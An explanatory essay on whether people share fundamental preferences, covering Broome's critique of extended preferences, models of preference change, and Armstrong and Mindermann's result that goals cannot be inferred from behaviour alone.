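The economists Serge-Christophe Kolm, John Harsanyi and Kenneth Arrow argued that everyone's fundamental preferences must be identical. They wanted to compare how well off different people are. This is difficult if preferences are our only evidence about well-being, because Joan's preferences rank her own possible lives, Peter's rank his, and nothing connects the two rankings.

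Their solution was "extended preferences", which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of a man who would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. If everybody ranked such lives in the same order, we could use that order to judge who is better off.

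To argue for a common order, Kolm first observes that when two people's preferences differ, something must make them differ. "Let us place this 'something' within the object of the preferences", Kolm writes, in a passage Broome quotes. Suppose Peter likes solitude because he grew up in a noisy house. We then ask whether people prefer solitude after a noisy childhood to company after a quiet one, rather than whether they prefer solitude to company. Similarly, Arrow counts the ability to enjoy wine as a good alongside the wine.

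Harsanyi supported the idea by arguing that if psychological laws determine preferences from a person's genes and history, anyone with the same genes and history would have the same preferences. So if the descriptions of the lives include all of these causes, the argument goes, nothing remains that could make two people rank those lives differently.

### One formula, opposite preferences

Broome shows what is wrong with this by using a simple formula for someone's preferences between comfort (c) and excitement (e) at age t:

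U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

The formula gives comfort more weight the older the person is. Suppose a comfortable life has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, and an exciting life has 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. With natural logarithms, a 25-year-old's score is 0.25 × 4.09 + 0.75 × 3.69 = 3.79 for the comfortable life and 0.25 × 3.69 + 0.75 × 4.09 = 3.99 for the exciting one. At 75 the weights are reversed, so the comfortable life scores 3.99 and the exciting one 3.79. The same formula therefore gives the two people opposite preferences.

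It is tempting to get a common ranking by comparing the numbers across ages. The comfortable life scores 3.99 at 75 and only 3.79 at 25, which might suggest that it is better to live it when old. But the numbers record only the order in which a person of a given age ranks the options. We could just as well divide each one by t/100, which gives a second formula:

V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

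| Age | U of (60, 40) | U of (40, 60) | V of (60, 40) | V of (40, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.79 | 3.99 | 15.16 | 15.97 |
| 75 | 3.99 | 3.79 | 5.32 | 5.05 |

Under both formulas, the 25-year-old chooses excitement and the 75-year-old chooses comfort. But under V, the comfortable life scores much higher at 25 than at 75. Since U and V describe the same preferences, we can't learn what anyone prefers by comparing scores across ages.

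The semicolon in the formula separates the things a person is choosing between from the causes of their preferences. Sometimes the same thing is both. In another of Broome's examples, comfort is addictive, so the weight a person gives comfort depends on how much of it they already have instead of on their age. Someone who has 60 units of comfort then prefers (60, 40) and someone who has 40 units prefers (40, 60), so each prefers the life they are living.

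We can't settle which life is better by scoring each one with the preferences of the person living it, because the two formulas describe the same preferences but give different results. The first gives both lives 3.93, while the second gives the comfortable life 6.55 and the exciting one 9.83.

Kolm's argument fails for the same reason. Broome prefers the life of an academic with an academic's values to the life of a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, and expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Describing the two lives in more detail, including what caused each person's values, does not remove the disagreement. Joan could consider Peter's life, including the noisy childhood and the love of solitude, and still not want it, because she would be judging it by the values her own history gave her.

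### Attempts to save the common ranking

Broome finds a second argument in Harsanyi and Arrow. If Joan took on all of Peter's characteristics, nothing of Joan would be left, so his life would be exactly as good for her as it is for him. The same goes for anyone else who imagines living it. If people prefer whatever would be better for them, they should all rank such lives in the same order. Harsanyi and Arrow accept that this applies only to rational and well-informed preferences.

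Broome accepts everything except the assumption that people prefer what would be better for them. Lives contain different sorts of goods, such as knowledge and luxury, and he doubts that any single scale ranks every combination of them. If none does, two well-informed people could weigh the goods differently without either making a mistake.

The argument would be more convincing if only one thing, such as happiness, made a life go well and everyone wanted as much of it as possible. But then the common ranking would come from that shared aim, as in psychological hedonism, and moving causes into the description would add nothing.

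Kolm replied to Broome in 1994, and Hammond's *Extending the Original Position* (2013) separates two of Kolm's claims in the dispute. The first is that a cause of preference can also be an object of preference. Broome had already allowed this, as in the example of addictive comfort. Hammond thinks a suitable mathematical description of people's "types" could make the claim precise, though nobody has fully constructed one. The second claim is that everyone has identical preferences once we describe types fully enough. Hammond finds no formal justification for this, and in Hammond's own model each person keeps a separate utility function for ranking the people they might be.

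Greaves and Lederman defend extended preferences against the charge that they make no sense. A woman can prefer to be cured even if she knows she will stay ill, so she can also prefer to be someone else while knowing she never will be. But they agree with Broome that people's extended preferences differ.

We would then have to combine the different rankings to find out who is better off, and the combined ranking can be circular. Suppose Joan and Peter each prefer the city to the village for their own lives. But everyone, including them, would rather be Joan in the village than Peter in the city, and Peter in the village than Joan in the city. If we respect all these preferences, Joan in the city is better off than Joan in the village, who is better off than Peter in the city, who is better off than Peter in the village, who is better off than Joan in the city.

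Greaves and Lederman argue that every solution has a serious drawback. We could overrule people's preferences about their own lives, accept that a great many comparisons have no answer, or adopt an account of how preferences determine well-being that Greaves and Lederman find deeply unattractive.

### When a change of taste is the better explanation

Broome's objection does not refute Stigler and Becker, because they want to explain behaviour and can do that without comparing one person's well-being with another's. But they still have to show that a stable taste explains behaviour better than a changing one.

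Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, distinguishes explanations by what they allow to change. "Conditioning" here means revising one's attitudes systematically.

| Model | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | Fundamental beliefs and desires |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | Fundamental desires |
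| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | None of these |

Only the first two are compatible with fixed tastes. They fit cases like one in Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change*, where someone is indifferent between two lottery tickets until they learn which one will win. But information can also change what a person wants. In a second example, an outgoing person loses interest in social events after learning from a letter that someone they love has died, even though the letter contained no news about social events.

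Generalised conditioning allows for such changes. Suppose Peter is considering a job in the family firm. He thinks there is a 90% chance that it would keep him close to his relatives, and apart from that the job is worth 1 to him. Closeness is worth −4 to him and distance 4, so the job is worth:

0.9 × (1 − 4) + 0.1 × (1 + 4) = −2.2

After his daughter is born, closeness is worth 4 to him and distance −4. The job is now worth:

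0.9 × (1 + 4) + 0.1 × (1 − 4) = 4.2

Peter's beliefs about the job are the same, but a more basic desire has changed, and his opinion of the job has changed with it.

A defender of fixed tastes could say that Peter always wanted support, and that after the birth his family became the easiest way to get it. That might be true, but if we invent a new commodity for each case, we no longer explain much. Stigler and Becker had to introduce euphoria to explain addiction, and social distinction to explain fashion, along with assumptions about the demand for each. Strohmaier and Messerli quote Bradley's objection that such assumptions may be just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. They also quote the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who object that people would need beliefs and preferences about an implausibly large number of finely distinguished options.

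Strohmaier and Messerli also point out that heroin acts on the brain, where people's preferences are stored. It would be surprising if the drug left all their fundamental preferences unchanged. Heroin use can grow while enjoyment falls, but the euphoria model predicts this too, so it does not settle whether fundamental preferences change.

Experiments that change people's circumstances can provide better evidence, because the researchers do not have to infer a hidden circumstance from the behaviour they want to explain. In *Searching for preference stability in a state dependent world*, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) used random assignment to change people's opportunities to earn an income. They measured willingness to take risks, competitiveness and confidence before and after the change. These measures appeared to be stable once the researchers accounted for the new opportunities.

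This supports only half of Stigler and Becker's proposal, that a person's tastes stay the same over time. In an earlier working paper, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014) reported considerable differences between people at any one time, and found that confidence seemed to depend on past experience. Other circumstances could explain those differences, but someone would have to identify them.

### What behaviour cannot settle

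Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour would not tell us what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this while studying how a machine might learn people's goals by watching them. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R represents everything the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into actions, and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation:

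p(R) = π

For any reward function at all, some planner will produce the observed behaviour. For example, a planner could ignore R completely and always output π. Suppose Joan visits her parents every Sunday. All of these explanations fit:

- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always picks the action she wants most.
- She wants to do anything except what she does, and always picks the action she wants least.
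- She doesn't want anything, and her actions are automatic.

Asking her would not rule any of them out, because her answers are part of her behaviour and the same planner could produce them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with such problems, doesn't help here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the explanation. Each of the three odd explanations needs little more than a description of Joan's behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.

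A sensible explanation of someone's behavior has to describe their biases, which takes a lot of information. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the sensible explanation to be longer than the odd ones, though they argue for this only informally. They do prove that if you reverse both the wants and the planner (the process that turns wants into actions) in a sensible explanation, you get another that is about as simple, in which the person wants the exact opposite.

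This makes it too easy to find a shared objective. We could choose any goal, such as preventing harm, attribute it to both Joan and Peter, and give each of them a planner that turns that goal into what they do. No observation of their behaviour could then prove us wrong. But we could just as easily give them the same planner, one that always picks the action they want most, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to what they want.

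In practice, people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these assumptions "normative" because nobody could learn them from behaviour alone. Even the experiments in which rats kept pressing a lever for a cue depend on the normative assumption that a rat doesn't work for things it dislikes.

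Researchers have tried to build such assumptions into their methods. Some assume a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate its strength together with the person's preferences. Another early attempt, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider promising, starts by assuming that people choose almost rationally, with random errors, and then adjusts the planner to fit their systematic mistakes. These methods can give definite answers, but the answers are only as reliable as the assumptions.

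### What a shared formula has to rule out

If people's values have causes, then some function maps those causes to each person's values, even those of Street's cruel but perfectly consistent Caligula. A shared formula of this kind would exist no matter what people valued, so it doesn't explain their values. A shared objective can explain them only if it rules out some combinations of circumstances and choices.

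Researchers therefore have to list the relevant circumstances in advance and measure them separately from the choices. If our only evidence that Joan is skilled at family life is that she often visits her family, the skill is just another name for her taste. We could instead test how much she knows about her relatives' lives, or how well she settles their quarrels.

The list also can't include the taste itself. Suppose that, from birth, Joan has enjoyed company and Peter has found it tiring. We could keep the same formula for both by saying that they differ in their ability to get enjoyment from company, but we would no longer be claiming that they have the same tastes in any ordinary sense. The twin studies make it likely that some inborn differences of this kind exist.

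Finally, the formula implies that people in the same listed circumstances make the same choices, apart from random error. If two listeners had the same skill, education, income and free time, but one regularly spent two hours a week on music and the other eight, the formula would be wrong. Its defenders could suggest that they had overlooked a circumstance, but would then need to show that this circumstance also predicts other people's choices.

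Stigler and Becker make some predictions that could prove false. They expect a price rise to reduce consumption a lot when practice makes a thing more rewarding, as with music, and only a little when use makes it less rewarding, as with heroin. If Joan's closeness to her family is a skill like listening to music, she should visit much less often after train fares double. However, Stigler and Becker also suggest using people's responses to prices to identify which kind of addiction they have. If Joan kept visiting just as often, someone could decide that visiting her family is more like using heroin. To rule that out, researchers would have to establish before the fares rise whether each visit makes the next one more or less rewarding.
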